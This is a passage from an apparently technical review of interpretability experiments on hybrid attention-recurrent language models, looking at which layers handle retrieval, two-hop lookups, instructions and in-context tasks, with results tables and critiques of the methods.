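| All attention heads | 100% | baseline | baseline |
| Five heads per layer | about 84% | 6 points lower | 9.1 points lower |
| No attention heads | 0 to 3% | about 42 points lower | 6.6 points lower |

Michalak and Abreu describe retrieval with 15% of the heads as near-perfect and say that the model kept 84% of its MMLU performance. The thesis reports relative drops of 16.4% on the needle test and 7.4% on MMLU, so the 84% is probably the needle-test score. If so, retrieval declined more than MMLU performance did, and "near-perfect" overstates the result.

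The loss of retrieval alone might explain the 42-point drop on MMLU. If Jamba uses the scheme that Bick and colleagues describe, it needs attention to find the right letter. The prompts also contained five solved examples, and Lieber and colleagues had found that a model without attention often failed to follow the format of such examples. However, Michalak acknowledges in the thesis that attention may also be essential for something other than retrieval.

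### Is the separation complete?

These results show that the three models need attention to retrieve the needle. Michalak and Abreu didn't test whether attention retrieves it alone, which would require changing the recurrent layers while leaving attention intact and checking whether retrieval survives. The recurrent layers may help compute the query that an attention head needs, as Zeng and colleagues found in the hybrids they studied.

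Removing only one kind of layer can mislead. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from Falcon-H1-0.5B, its MMLU score fell from 0.568 to 0.228. When they removed recurrence instead, it fell to 0.224. Someone who had run only one of these tests might have concluded that MMLU performance depends solely on the kind of layer they removed.

Zeroing all the attention heads can also cause a general breakdown in the model's output. In one case, RecurrentGemma-2B answered a question by repeating "I am a programmer". The earlier Groningen study found only a modest loss of text quality, so such breakdowns may not explain most failures, but the needle scores can't distinguish them from retrieval failures.

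Another problem is that the method chooses heads by entropy. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token of the text has low entropy, but it may contribute almost nothing to the answer. Jamba did slightly better on GLUE with no attention heads than with five per layer, which suggests that the selection was poor. Michalak and Abreu suggest that their method may remove the wrong heads and leave a broken retrieval mechanism that misleads the model. The method also chooses heads afresh as the model runs, so different heads may be active at different tokens, and the result doesn't identify a fixed 15% of heads that handle retrieval.

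Another of their experiments raises more direct doubts. They changed RecurrentGemma-2B's attention weights separately while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the answer. The table shows some combinations of these changes.

| Attention while reading the prompt | Attention while answering | Needle score |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 50.3% |
| unchanged | needle hidden | 3.7% |
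| unchanged | only the needle visible | 85.7% |
| off | unchanged | 68.8% |
| off | only the needle visible | 17.0% |
| needle hidden | needle hidden | 0.0% |

The unchanged model finds only about half of the needle, and several interventions that should harm it raise its score, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. Switching attention off while the model processed the prompt raised the score to 68.8%. But in the earlier experiment, removing even a few attention heads during both prompt processing and answering reduced the same model's score to about 20%, although removing them only during answering did little harm. Michalak and Abreu suggest that errors accumulate in the KV cache, but that doesn't explain why the model did well when it filled the cache with attention switched off.

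The 68.8% result also suggests a role for the recurrent layers. With attention off while the model read the prompt, only the recurrent layers could move information between tokens, so those layers must have supplied anything the stored keys and values contained about neighbouring tokens. When the model began to answer, its attention heads could still use those keys and values to find the needle. The recurrent layers may have contributed little if the keys described only their own tokens, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they helped.

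The 3.7% result is small but relevant. RecurrentGemma's attention covers only the last 2,048 tokens while it generates an answer. Michalak reports that the partial successes with a hidden needle occurred in longer prompts, where the needle lay outside this window, so attention couldn't have read it directly even if the researchers hadn't hidden it. Michalak suggests that the information survived in the first word of the answer or in the cached keys and values of later tokens. The recurrent state is another possible route, because it also carries information forward from the prompt. Nobody tested which of these routes the model used.

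Finally, the three models are a narrow sample. Two are RecurrentGemma models, whose recurrent state has no direct lookup by key, so their recurrent layers are unlikely to retrieve items as attention does. None of the three uses Gated DeltaNet. All the prompts also asked for the same sentence, so the results may partly reflect how the models handle that sentence.

*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) assumes only that recall over long distances depends "disproportionately" on some of the softmax-attention layers, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* supports it with probes on small hybrids and an analysis of individual heads that included Olmo Hybrid 7B. In hybrids that could recall an item, the answer abruptly became readable at the last token, and a small set of attention heads accounted for the change. These results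 show where the answer appears, but not what the earlier recurrent layers contributed to it.

Attention in a hybrid may also retrieve items differently from attention in a transformer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted models' predictions by three known retrieval mechanisms. Nearly half of the predictions from RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B fitted none of them. The study does not establish whether these models use another mechanism or are too small to retrieve reliably.

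### Keeping only the retrieval heads

If retrieval depends on a few attention heads, replacing the rest with recurrent heads should do little harm. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They removed each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much worse the model became at dictionary lookups. They then kept the top heads, replaced the others with a form of Mamba-2, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

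| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup (%) | SWDE: extracting facts from web pages (%) | Knowledge tests, relative to Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 101.9 |
| original Llama | 99.3 | 78.6 | 100.0 |

Ten heads, or 2% of the original heads, restored nearly all retrieval, while knowledge scores hardly changed. A hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern.

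The researchers also tested whether retrieval stayed in the attention heads after this training. They again removed one head at a time, this time from the version with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, and counted a head as critical if the model's accuracy on dictionary lookups then fell below 70%. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical, compared with 5 of the 492 recurrent heads.

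An attention head was therefore far more likely to be critical than a recurrent one. But this comparison favours attention, because the researchers had kept those 20 heads for their importance in the same task. Five of the 16 critical heads were recurrent. Disabling one of these, in layer 9, cut accuracy to 1.6%, and only three attention heads caused a larger drop when disabled. The experiment doesn't show what this recurrent head does. It might store part of the dictionary or supply information that an attention head needs for its lookup.

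Shrinking the recurrent state gave similar results. Bick and colleagues kept the 20 attention heads and reduced the state dimension of the recurrent heads from 64 to 8. Accuracy on dictionary lookups fell from 99.3% to 90.0%, and it fell to 72.6% with a dimension of 4. Knowledge scores stayed close to those of the original Llama. Because the smaller state harmed retrieval more than knowledge in this hybrid, Bick and colleagues conclude that some recurrent heads still support retrieval.

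## What do the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval?

Recurrent layers help determine which item an attention layer looks up, and in some hybrids they can also read a fact from their own state. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies that changed the recurrent layers' activity while attention kept working. Zeng and colleagues traced how a hybrid finds a word in a short dictionary, and Kale and colleagues studied questions that take two lookups to answer.

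### The dictionary task

Zeng and colleagues built their eight-pair dictionaries from 22 keys and 20 names of colours and materials, with entries such as "mango=wood". The pairs are random, so a model can't rely on knowledge from training to answer. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, answers almost every prompt correctly.

The 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B form eight blocks of three, each followed by an attention layer. In Zeng and colleagues' truncation test, the answer first appeared at layer 19, an attention layer they call the "reader". With 24 of its 32 layers, the model reached 94% of its full retrieval score but only 47% of its full score on knowledge tests, after correction for guessing.

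Zeng and colleagues then removed or transplanted the output of one recurrent block at a time. Two blocks stood out, and they named the result the Encode–Address circuit. The Encode block is layers 0 to 2, at the bottom of the model, and the Address block is layers 16 to 18, just before the reader.

### The Encode block preserves token identity

Removing the output of layers 0 to 2 reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, and removing layer 0 alone reduced it to 5%. But transplanting these layers' output at the last token never changed the answer, so their output at that token doesn't determine which word the model looks up.

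Zeng and colleagues tested what the block does by changing a dictionary entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then restoring the block's output for "red" at the changed token. The model answered "red" in 98% of cases. The same method worked when they swapped two keys. Restoring the token's original input vector worked every time, while restoring the output of any other block never did. The block therefore passes on information already present in its input.

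They also replaced the whole block with a linear map fitted to the block's recorded inputs and outputs. The map processes each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100%, although perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7. The first block therefore doesn't need its recurrent state for this task. Later layers probably depend on each token's identity being in the form the block normally produces.

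The drop to 1% is also not specific to retrieval, since the same removal left the model barely able to predict any text.

In this task, the Encode block maps each token separately, so it can't combine information across tokens. Other layers must join each dictionary word to its value. Zeng and colleagues compare the block to the gather step that Bick and colleagues found, but in that step a head summarises a stretch of text, which the Encode block can't do here.

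### The Address block sets the reader's query

In the earlier transplants, copying the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last token made the model answer the donor's question in 99% of pairs. The block could do this by changing the reader's query, which comes from the last token, or by changing the keys of the dictionary entries.

Zeng and colleagues separated these possibilities by running the model with and without the block's output and recombining the queries and keys from the two runs. In the intact model, the reader gave the requested entry about 230 times the typical weight of another entry. When only the query was computed without the block, this ratio fell to about 4, and the requested entry received the most attention in only about half of the prompts. When only the keys were computed without the block, the ratio was still about 120, and the requested entry always received the most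 attention. Transplanting the block's output at the dictionary positions also did not redirect the answer. The Address block therefore acts mainly on the query, whereas the earlier layer in the induction circuit prepares the keys.

Comparing output, input and state transplants showed that the block takes the requested word from its recurrent state. Copying the states of the first block or of the block before the Address block had no effect.

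Earlier blocks help compute what the Address block adds. Zeng and colleagues found that donor outputs still redirected the answer when they removed one of three earlier blocks while producing those outputs, but not when they removed all three. The three blocks apparently supply overlapping information, so the Address block does not depend on any single one.

In these tests, the Address block's state has to carry only one word over a few tokens, which is much easier than storing a dictionary. The prompt names the requested word in the question and again in the opening of the answer, a few tokens before the prompt ends.

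### Why removing the Address block changes so little

Without the Address block, Qwen3.5-9B still answers correctly because two later attention layers, 23 and 27, can also find the answer. According to Zeng and colleagues, the recurrent blocks after the Address block also carry a weaker signal about the requested word.

Suppose the Address block contributes 10 units for the requested word and the later blocks contribute 3. Removing the Address block leaves 3 units for the requested word and none against it. A transplant instead gives 10 units for the donor's word and 3 for the host's.

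How well the backup works depends on the prompt format and the model. When the dictionary stated each value before its key, as in "iron is the value of elder", removing the Address block reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 76%. On the original format, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a 1-billion-parameter Granite 4.0-H model. In larger Qwen models, several blocks share the work.

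Tests on single layers would have missed the Address block. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the block's three layers changed none of the answers, and removing any one left accuracy at 99% or higher. The most effective single-layer transplant moved only 10% of the reader's attention to the donor's entry, whereas transplanting the whole block moved 78%.

A likely reason is that the other two layers still write the host's word into the residual stream. If each layer adds 3 to the match between the query and the requested entry, transplanting one layer gives the donor's entry a score of 3 and the host's entry a score of 6. Softmax turns a difference of 3 into a ratio of about 20 to 1, so the reader still attends to the host's entry. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure each layer's contribution separately. The contributions may be distributed differently in other models. In the small Granite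 model, one layer out of nine redirected 93% of answers by itself.

### Two-hop questions and the crossed transplant

Kale and colleagues used questions that, unlike the dictionary question, don't name the word to look up. For example, if a story states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first find "Alice" and then use this name to find "garden". The researchers call the intermediate name the key.

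Just before answering such a lookup, a model might hold the key ("Alice"), the position of the relevant fact in the list, or the answer itself. To tell these apart, Kale and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from a donor story into a recipient story where each possibility predicts a different answer.

In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 contains the fact that Alice is in the office. In the recipient story, the question is about a pen, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall. Bob's location is on row 14. After the transplant, the remaining layers process the donor's activity together with the recipient's facts.

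| What the copied activity contains | Place it should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | office |
| The key, "Alice" | garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | kitchen |
| None of these | no preference for the three over hall |

A transplant can raise or lower the scores of all places together, so Kale and colleagues subtracted the change for "hall". If Δℓ is the change in a place's logit, the key effect is

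κ = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall).

They calculated the row effect with "kitchen" and the answer effect with "office" in the same way. They also varied which place had which role, so that a model's preference for one word couldn't produce the result.

The example uses names and places for readability, but the prompts in the main tests used three-letter codes that led to other codes and finally to a two-digit number. In Nemotron-H-8B, a transplant just before layer 40, the last attention layer, gave a key effect of 1.13 logits and a row effect of 0.36. In the example, effects of this size would triple the odds of "garden" against "hall" and raise the odds of "kitchen" against "hall" by about 40%. The transplanted activity therefore carried mainly the key, along with a weaker pointer to the row.

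When the key and the row pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first among seven candidates in 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. When Kale and colleagues kept the donor fixed and gave Alice a new location in the recipient story, the new location ranked first in 86% of cases.

*Shifting Mechanisms* used a related transplant on three other hybrids and also found a mixture, with the content of the entries mattering more than position in all three. Position accounted for about 42% of the predictions that fitted a known mechanism in Qwen3.5-4B, and about 37% in both RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B. Content accounted for the rest.

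### Attention converts the key into the answer

Kale and colleagues repeated the transplant at the input of every layer to find the one that turns "Alice" into a place. If they copied the residual stream before the conversion, the later layers used the key and favoured "garden", but if they copied it afterwards, it already contained "office". The increase in the answer effect from one layer's input to the next shows how much of the conversion happened in that layer.

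In Nemotron-H-8B, 28 layers move information between tokens, and the four that use attention accounted for 95% of this increase. Attention's share ranged from 88% to 96% across the five sequential hybrids measured. It depended partly on the task. When the answers were places instead of numbers, attention's share in Nemotron-H fell to 86%, and recurrent layers after the last attention layer accounted for most of the difference.

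A few heads account for most of the key effect. Kale and colleagues recorded how the transplant changed the output of each of layer 40's 32 heads, then added only the changes from eight selected heads to an otherwise unmodified run. This reproduced nearly the whole effect, more than any of the random sets of eight heads did. Holding all 32 heads at their original outputs removed the effect. In a 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.0-H model, eight heads reproduced 69 to 75% of the effect.

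Kale and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with those from the donor story, and most of the key effect disappeared. The heads must therefore have combined the donor's key with the recipient's facts rather than simply passing on an answer from the donor story.

### Recurrent layers carry the key to attention

Kale and colleagues tested whether recurrent layers help carry the key to these attention heads. They prepared two donor stories, one that leads to Alice and one that leads to Bob, with the same final answer on the same row. While the model processed the Alice story, they replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers at the last token with those from the Bob story. They then copied the residual stream from just before the converting attention layer into the recipient. If the selected layers carry the key, the lookup should shift from Alice's place to Bob's.

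The table shows how much of a normal lookup of Bob this created and how much of the lookup of Alice remained. Kale and colleagues selected the layers that had added most to the key effect in a separate test, where the comparison layers had added almost nothing.

| Model | Recurrent layers replaced | Bob's lookup | Alice's lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | three selected | 31% | 10% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | three comparison | 26% | 72% |
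| Granite 4.0-H, 3 billion parameters | one selected | 20% | 18% |
| Granite 4.0-H, 3 billion parameters | one comparison | 0% | 102% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | one selected | 39% | 70% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | one comparison | 0% | 98% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | four selected | 51% | 30% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | four comparison | 2% | 100% |

In all four models, replacing the selected outputs weakened the lookup of Alice and produced a partial lookup of Bob. In Nemotron-H, replacing the comparison layers' outputs produced almost as much lookup of Bob, so only the weaker lookup of Alice clearly distinguishes the selected layers from the comparison layers. General damage doesn't explain that weakening, because the lookup stayed almost unchanged when Kale and colleagues took the replacement outputs from a story with the same key but a different final answer.

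Attention probably also helps to find the key. In each of the five sequential hybrids, a probe could read "Alice" from the residual stream much more accurately after one particular attention layer than before it. Some of Nemotron-H's selected recurrent layers come before that layer and others after it, so the experiment doesn't show which of them computed the key and which only passed it on.

The test also replaced the recurrent layers' outputs rather than their states. A recurrent layer's output depends on both its state and the current token's residual stream, so the key may have reached the layer through either. Zeng and colleagues separated these routes for the dictionary task, but nobody has separated them for these two-hop questions.

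Nemotron 3 Nano gives a clearer example of a recurrent layer that supplies a key between two attention layers. The key's effect falls across attention layer 33, which uses the key, then rises again before attention layer 42. Kale and colleagues weakened the key before layer 33 to see what later layers added. Replacing the output of recurrent layer 37 then removed 64% of the remaining lookup at layer 42, and restoring the original output recovered 57% of that loss. Replacing the output of another recurrent layer nearby had no such effect.

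### A task that needs both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues proved that this division of work can give a hybrid an ability that neither kind of layer has alone. In their task, a program contains a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the bit that one of them points to. Suppose the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, counting positions from zero, and a points to position 1 and b to position 3. After a and b are swapped, a points to position 3, so the correct answer for a is 0.

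Gated DeltaNet layers can keep track of the swaps, and an attention layer can use the resulting position to look up the bit. Attention can also retrieve the five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then swap them. A purely recurrent model fails when the list is too long for its state. A transformer with a fixed number of layers fails when there are too many swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. In trials with small trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists grew longer and the number of swaps increased, while the other two got worse.

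The proof requires negative eigenvalues, which Olmo Hybrid has and Qwen3.5 lacks. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a hybrid learns to combine its layers well. *Physics of Language Models* reports that none of its hybrids, which varied in layout and share of attention, could answer two-hop questions reliably. The models that Kale and colleagues studied did better but still made mistakes. Nemotron-H-8B chose the right answer from seven candidates in about 84% of the main prompts.

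### Reading from the recurrent state after the last attention layer

In Nemotron-H-8B, five Mamba-2 layers come after the last attention layer. If these layers look up a fact at the last token, they have to read it from their own states. Kale and colleagues tested this by changing one stored fact.

They ran the model on a test prompt about the ball, Alice and the garden. At the last token, they replaced the states of the five late layers with states from another prompt, while the residual stream and the stored convolution inputs still came from the test prompt. They did this with two replacement prompts that differed only in where Alice and Bob were.

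| | Test prompt | Control replacement | Exchanged replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? | Where is the cup? | Where is the cup? |
| Correct answer | garden | hall | hall |

Both replacement prompts ask about Carol's cup, so the answer to each is "hall". If the late layers only passed on a finished answer, both replacements would have the same effect. If the late layers look up Alice in their states, the exchanged version should favour "kitchen".

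It did so in four of the seven hybrids tested. The table's second column shows how the exchange changed the odds of "kitchen" against "garden". For the third column, Kale and colleagues also left out the last attention layer's contribution at the last token. This column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the exchange then made "kitchen" the top answer in place of "garden".

| Model | Change in odds | Increase in top answers without the last attention update |
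|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | × 2.7 | 22 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | × 1.7 | 11 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | × 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | × 1.3 | 1.4 |

In normal operation, the top answer usually stayed the same because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. If "garden" is 20 times as likely as "kitchen", dividing those odds by 2.7 still leaves it about 7 times as likely. Some answers did change, and Nemotron-H's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower with the exchanged states than with the control states.

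Kale and colleagues also checked how the late layers found the fact. They rearranged the replacement prompt so that Alice's place was no longer on her usual row. The odds favoured Alice's new place over the place on her usual row by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. Swapping two places unrelated to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06. The layers therefore read the state by key, as the Mamba-2 update rule allows.

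This route contributes little to ordinary answers. When Kale and colleagues replaced the five late layers' outputs at the last token with average values, Nemotron-H's accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. Doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The late lookup depends on the kind of answer. It disappeared in Nemotron-H when the answers were room numbers instead of places, although the model answered those questions more accurately. Kale and colleagues ruled out the length of the numbers as the cause but found no other explanation.

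### Is retrieval exclusive to attention?

Michalak and Abreu base their claim that recurrent layers "contribute nothing" to retrieval on the failure of hybrids without attention. A hybrid that used the Encode–Address circuit would also fail this test, because even if its recurrent layers prepared a perfect query, no attention layer would be left to match it against the stored keys.

RecurrentGemma-9B appears in both studies, so their results can be compared more directly. When Kale and colleagues replaced the output of one of its recurrent layers, part of the lookup shifted from Alice to Bob. Its recurrent layers therefore influence what attention retrieves, at least on two-hop questions. They found no late reading from its state, so the results give no reason to think that its recurrent layers can replace attention. Nobody has run either test on Jamba.

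The findings of Afendulev and colleagues seem harder to reconcile, since they include Qwen3.5-9B, the model in which Zeng and colleagues found the circuit. They had the model read a dictionary and then asked it for values. It answered none of 600 questions correctly when they kept only the recurrent states, compared with 94% when they kept only the KV cache.

But the question came after the dictionary, and the model processed it normally in both conditions, so the recurrent layers could still put the requested word into the query. Attention could use that query to find the right dictionary entry when it had the KV cache, but had no entries to search without it. The Encode–Address circuit predicts both results, because its recurrent state carries the request and the KV cache holds the answer.

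Carrying a request also takes much less space than storing a dictionary. This may help explain why the hybrid that Bick and colleagues built from Llama still answered most dictionary questions with a much smaller state, although they didn't test what that state contained.

Researchers still disagree about whether the recurrent state can supply the answer itself. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that it doesn't work as an addressable memory, whereas Kale and colleagues found late layers that read a place from it by key. The studies used different hybrids and different measures for these tests. Afendulev and colleagues counted an answer only if its first word was exactly right, while Kale and colleagues could detect a small change in the correct answer's odds. A state that raises those odds by a factor of 2.7 could still fail almost every exact-match test.

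The zero score may also have causes besides missing information. The dictionaries had 15 to 30 entries, so choosing a listed value at random would have given 20 to 40 correct answers out of 600. The model evidently wasn't choosing among the listed values. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that dropping one cache creates an unnatural combination, which could cause part of the failure. Exchanging two facts in the late recurrent states of Qwen3.5-9B, with attention intact, would show whether this model can also read from its state.

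## Which layers carry instructions, tasks and style?

In several hybrids, instructions about how to answer, such as which language to use, take effect mainly through the recurrent state. Tasks that the model must infer from examples seem to depend more on attention, but the evidence for this comes from different models and a different method.

### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev and colleagues use a method called split-prefill, which divides each prompt into a context and a query. The model first reads only the context, and the researchers save its KV cache and its recurrent states, including the stored inputs of the short convolutions. The model then reads the query with both memories, with only the KV cache, or with only the recurrent states. Every layer processes the query normally, so the conditions differ only in what the model retains from the context.

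Two of the four tasks require exact retrieval. In one, the model looks up a value in a dictionary, and in the other, it names the item at a given position in a list of 4 to 10 items. The other two tasks test how the model answers. In the language task, the context contains an instruction such as "Answer only in French", and the query is an ordinary question in English. In the persona task, the context describes a character, such as a pirate or a detective, and a separate language model judges whether the answer to a neutral question fits that character. The table shows the percentage of successful answers.

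| Model | Task | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | List position | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Language | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Dictionary | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | List position | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Language | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Persona | 71 | 6 | 28 |

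The models used the requested language in 70 to 79% of their answers when they had only the recurrent state, but almost never when they had only the KV cache, even though the cache still held keys and values for every word of the instruction. The persona result is weaker. Falcon-H1-3B lost more than half of its score when it had only the state, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 scored slightly higher with only the KV cache (29%) than with only the state (25%).

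Afendulev and colleagues also tried keeping only part of a memory in Qwen3.5-4B. They had to keep the KV cache of all the attention layers to preserve retrieval, and the states of all the recurrent layers, not just those in the lower half of the model, to preserve the manner of answering.

With only the KV cache, a model can report an instruction that it doesn't follow. Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should use. With only the cache, it gave the English name, such as "French", in 90% of cases and the name in the language itself, such as "Français", in 5%. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%. They conclude that the cache lets the model recall the instruction, while the state makes it act on it. But "Français" is also a correct answer, so the state must have conveyed which language the instruction named. The test used only 20 prompts, and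 Falcon-H1-3B didn't fit the pattern. It gave the name in the language itself more often with the cache alone (40%) than with the state alone (10%).

### Combining memories from two contexts

Split-prefill pairs a full memory with an empty one, and this unnatural pairing could cause part of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues' second method, state-swap, avoids the empty memory. For example, context A might define "lamp" as "river" and ask for answers in French, while context B defines "lamp" as "stone" and asks for German. The model reads each context separately. The researchers then combine the KV cache from A with the recurrent states from B and ask for the value of "lamp". If the cache supplies facts and the state sets the language, the model should answer "river" in a German sentence.

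In both Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, at least 99% of answers took the value from the context that supplied the KV cache and the language from the context that supplied the state. This is stronger evidence about language than split-prefill provides, because the KV cache contained a competing instruction, and the model answered in German even though attention could read the request for French.

Both memories come from complete, ordinary contexts, so an empty memory can't explain this result. However, no single text would produce the combination, and like other transplants, the swap shows which source prevails when two conflict. The losing source may still have some influence. In Falcon-H1-34B, only 71 to 72% of answers followed the expected sources for both value and language. The value was correct every time, so every failure was in the language. This model also followed the language instruction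 in 25% of cases with the KV cache alone, which suggests that its attention has some control over language.

The swap also shows only where the information is stored when the query begins, not which layers interpreted the instruction. While the model reads a context, both kinds of layer add to the residual stream, and each stores in its own memory what it computes from that stream. An attention layer could therefore detect 'Answer only in French' and pass the result to a later recurrent layer, which then stores it.

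### False memories of "sleep" and "sunlight"

Afendulev and colleagues then examined what the recurrent state preserves about a list of words, using a psychology test that induces false memories in people. The context lists words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "blanket", and the query asks whether the exact word "sleep" was among them. "Sleep" is related to all the listed words but isn't on the list. The table shows how often the models answered yes, in percent.

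| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B, state only | Qwen3.5-4B, KV cache only | Falcon-H1-3B, state only | Falcon-H1-3B, KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the list | 98 | 71 | 72 | 71 |
| Absent but related to the list | 87 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Absent and unrelated | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B could identify the list's topic but could hardly distinguish a listed word from a related one. The state therefore holds information about the list, and not only style, despite the zero scores on retrieval. The model can't use that information to name an item, which requires much more detail than recognising a topic. The recurrent memory that Villani transferred between two Qwen3.5 models was also specific to its document.

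The update rule may explain the false memories. If related words have similar keys, a query for "sleep" partly matches many stored items, and the layer adds up what it reads from them. In a purely additive state, nine words whose keys each have a dot product of 0.3 with the query would have a combined weight of 2.7, compared with 1 for a single exact match. Softmax attention can separate these cases better because it gives disproportionate weight to the strongest match. Afendulev and colleagues didn't measure the keys, so this remains a hypothesis.

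In the other test, the model was given a list containing compound words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked whether it contained "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes in 32% of cases. The rate was 18% when the list contained only the first part of the compound, 5% when it contained only the second part and 10% when the word was unrelated. For Falcon-H1-3B, the corresponding rates were 15%, 6%, 4% and 1%.

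Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but not which parts belonged together. The effect is modest, though, and similarity in meaning could explain some of it, since "sunlight" is related to both "sunflower" and "moonlight". The effect disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, which gave 52% false answers when both parts were present and 50 to 52% when only one was. In the "sleep" test, that model also showed no difference between the two memories, accepting 29% of the related words with either one alone.

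### Function vectors

A prompt can also convey a task through examples, without stating any instruction. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model should answer "Lima". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads in transformers carry a compact representation of such a task, which they call a function vector. Researchers extract it as follows:

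1. They run the model on many prompts with examples of one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then insert one head's average output at a time and measure how much the logit of the correct answer rises.
3. They add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. This sum is the function vector.

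If researchers add a function vector to a prompt that contains only "Peru:", the model can perform the vector's task without any examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the token right before an answer, such as the colon in this prompt.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for the same mechanism in two hybrids, Hymba-1.5B, which runs attention and Mamba in parallel, and Zamba2-1.2B, a sequential hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. They also studied a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model of similar size. They treated each Mamba-2 head as the counterpart of an attention head. Mamba isn't divided into heads, so they used each whole Mamba layer as the counterpart instead.

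One group of 17 tasks, such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and translating words, relied on knowledge from training. In both hybrids, most of the heads with the largest effects on these tasks were attention heads. Wang and colleagues then gave the models prompts without examples and added each selected head's average output for the task to that head. Accuracy rose considerably when they steered the attention heads but only slightly when they steered the recurrent ones.

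The number of selected attention heads means little in Hymba, where 800 of the 832 heads are attention heads. The concentration of selected heads in attention is more remarkable in Zamba2, where only 192 of 2,560 are attention heads. Wang and colleagues also steered all the heads in one layer at a time, and attention again had the larger effect in both hybrids. In Hymba, steering the attention heads alone didn't match the result of steering both kinds, so the recurrent heads also contributed.

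### Why Mamba-2 complicates the comparison

Steering with function vectors worked in the Mamba model but hardly improved the Mamba-2 model. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of Mamba-2's top heads with averages over all the tasks in a group, accuracy fell about as much as in the other models. They infer that these heads matter for some reason other than carrying the task, and suggest that each Mamba-2 head may be too small to represent a task. If the model spreads the task over many heads, adding vectors to only some of them could miss most of it.

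A weak response to steering in Zamba2 doesn't show that attention has taken over learning from examples. Zamba2's recurrent layers are Mamba-2, and steering had little effect on Mamba-2 even in a model without attention, where the recurrent layers had to handle all learning from examples. Hymba gives better evidence because its recurrent layers are of a type that did respond to steering in a purely recurrent model.

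The other 16 tasks required understanding a passage in the prompt, such as classifying its sentiment or detecting hate speech. The important heads were less concentrated and mostly differed from those for the knowledge tasks. Steering brought smaller and less consistent gains, and steering the recurrent heads lowered accuracy in both hybrids. Wang and colleagues conclude that function vectors aren't central to these tasks. They didn't study other mechanisms, such as induction heads, so their results don't show how the hybrids perform them.

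### Do these findings conflict?

Afendulev and colleagues found that the manner of answering depends on the recurrent state, while Wang and colleagues found that attention heads carry the task. These findings can both be true because the experiments measured different things. A function vector describes what heads add to the residual stream just before the answer, while split-prefill and state-swap experiments show which memory carries information from the context to the query. Examples also differ from a general instruction such as "Answer only in French" because they pair questions with answers. Attention can retrieve information from these pairs one by one when the model answers, as the heads that attend to earlier labels in Jamba appear to do.

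The difference between attention and recurrence is more complicated than facts versus style. Three of the knowledge tasks were translations from English into French, German and Spanish, where the task determines the language of the answer. If these tasks behaved like the rest of their group, attention heads helped set the output language in Hymba and Zamba2. The two studies had no hybrid in common, and Hymba and Zamba2 are much smaller than most of the models Afendulev and colleagues tested.

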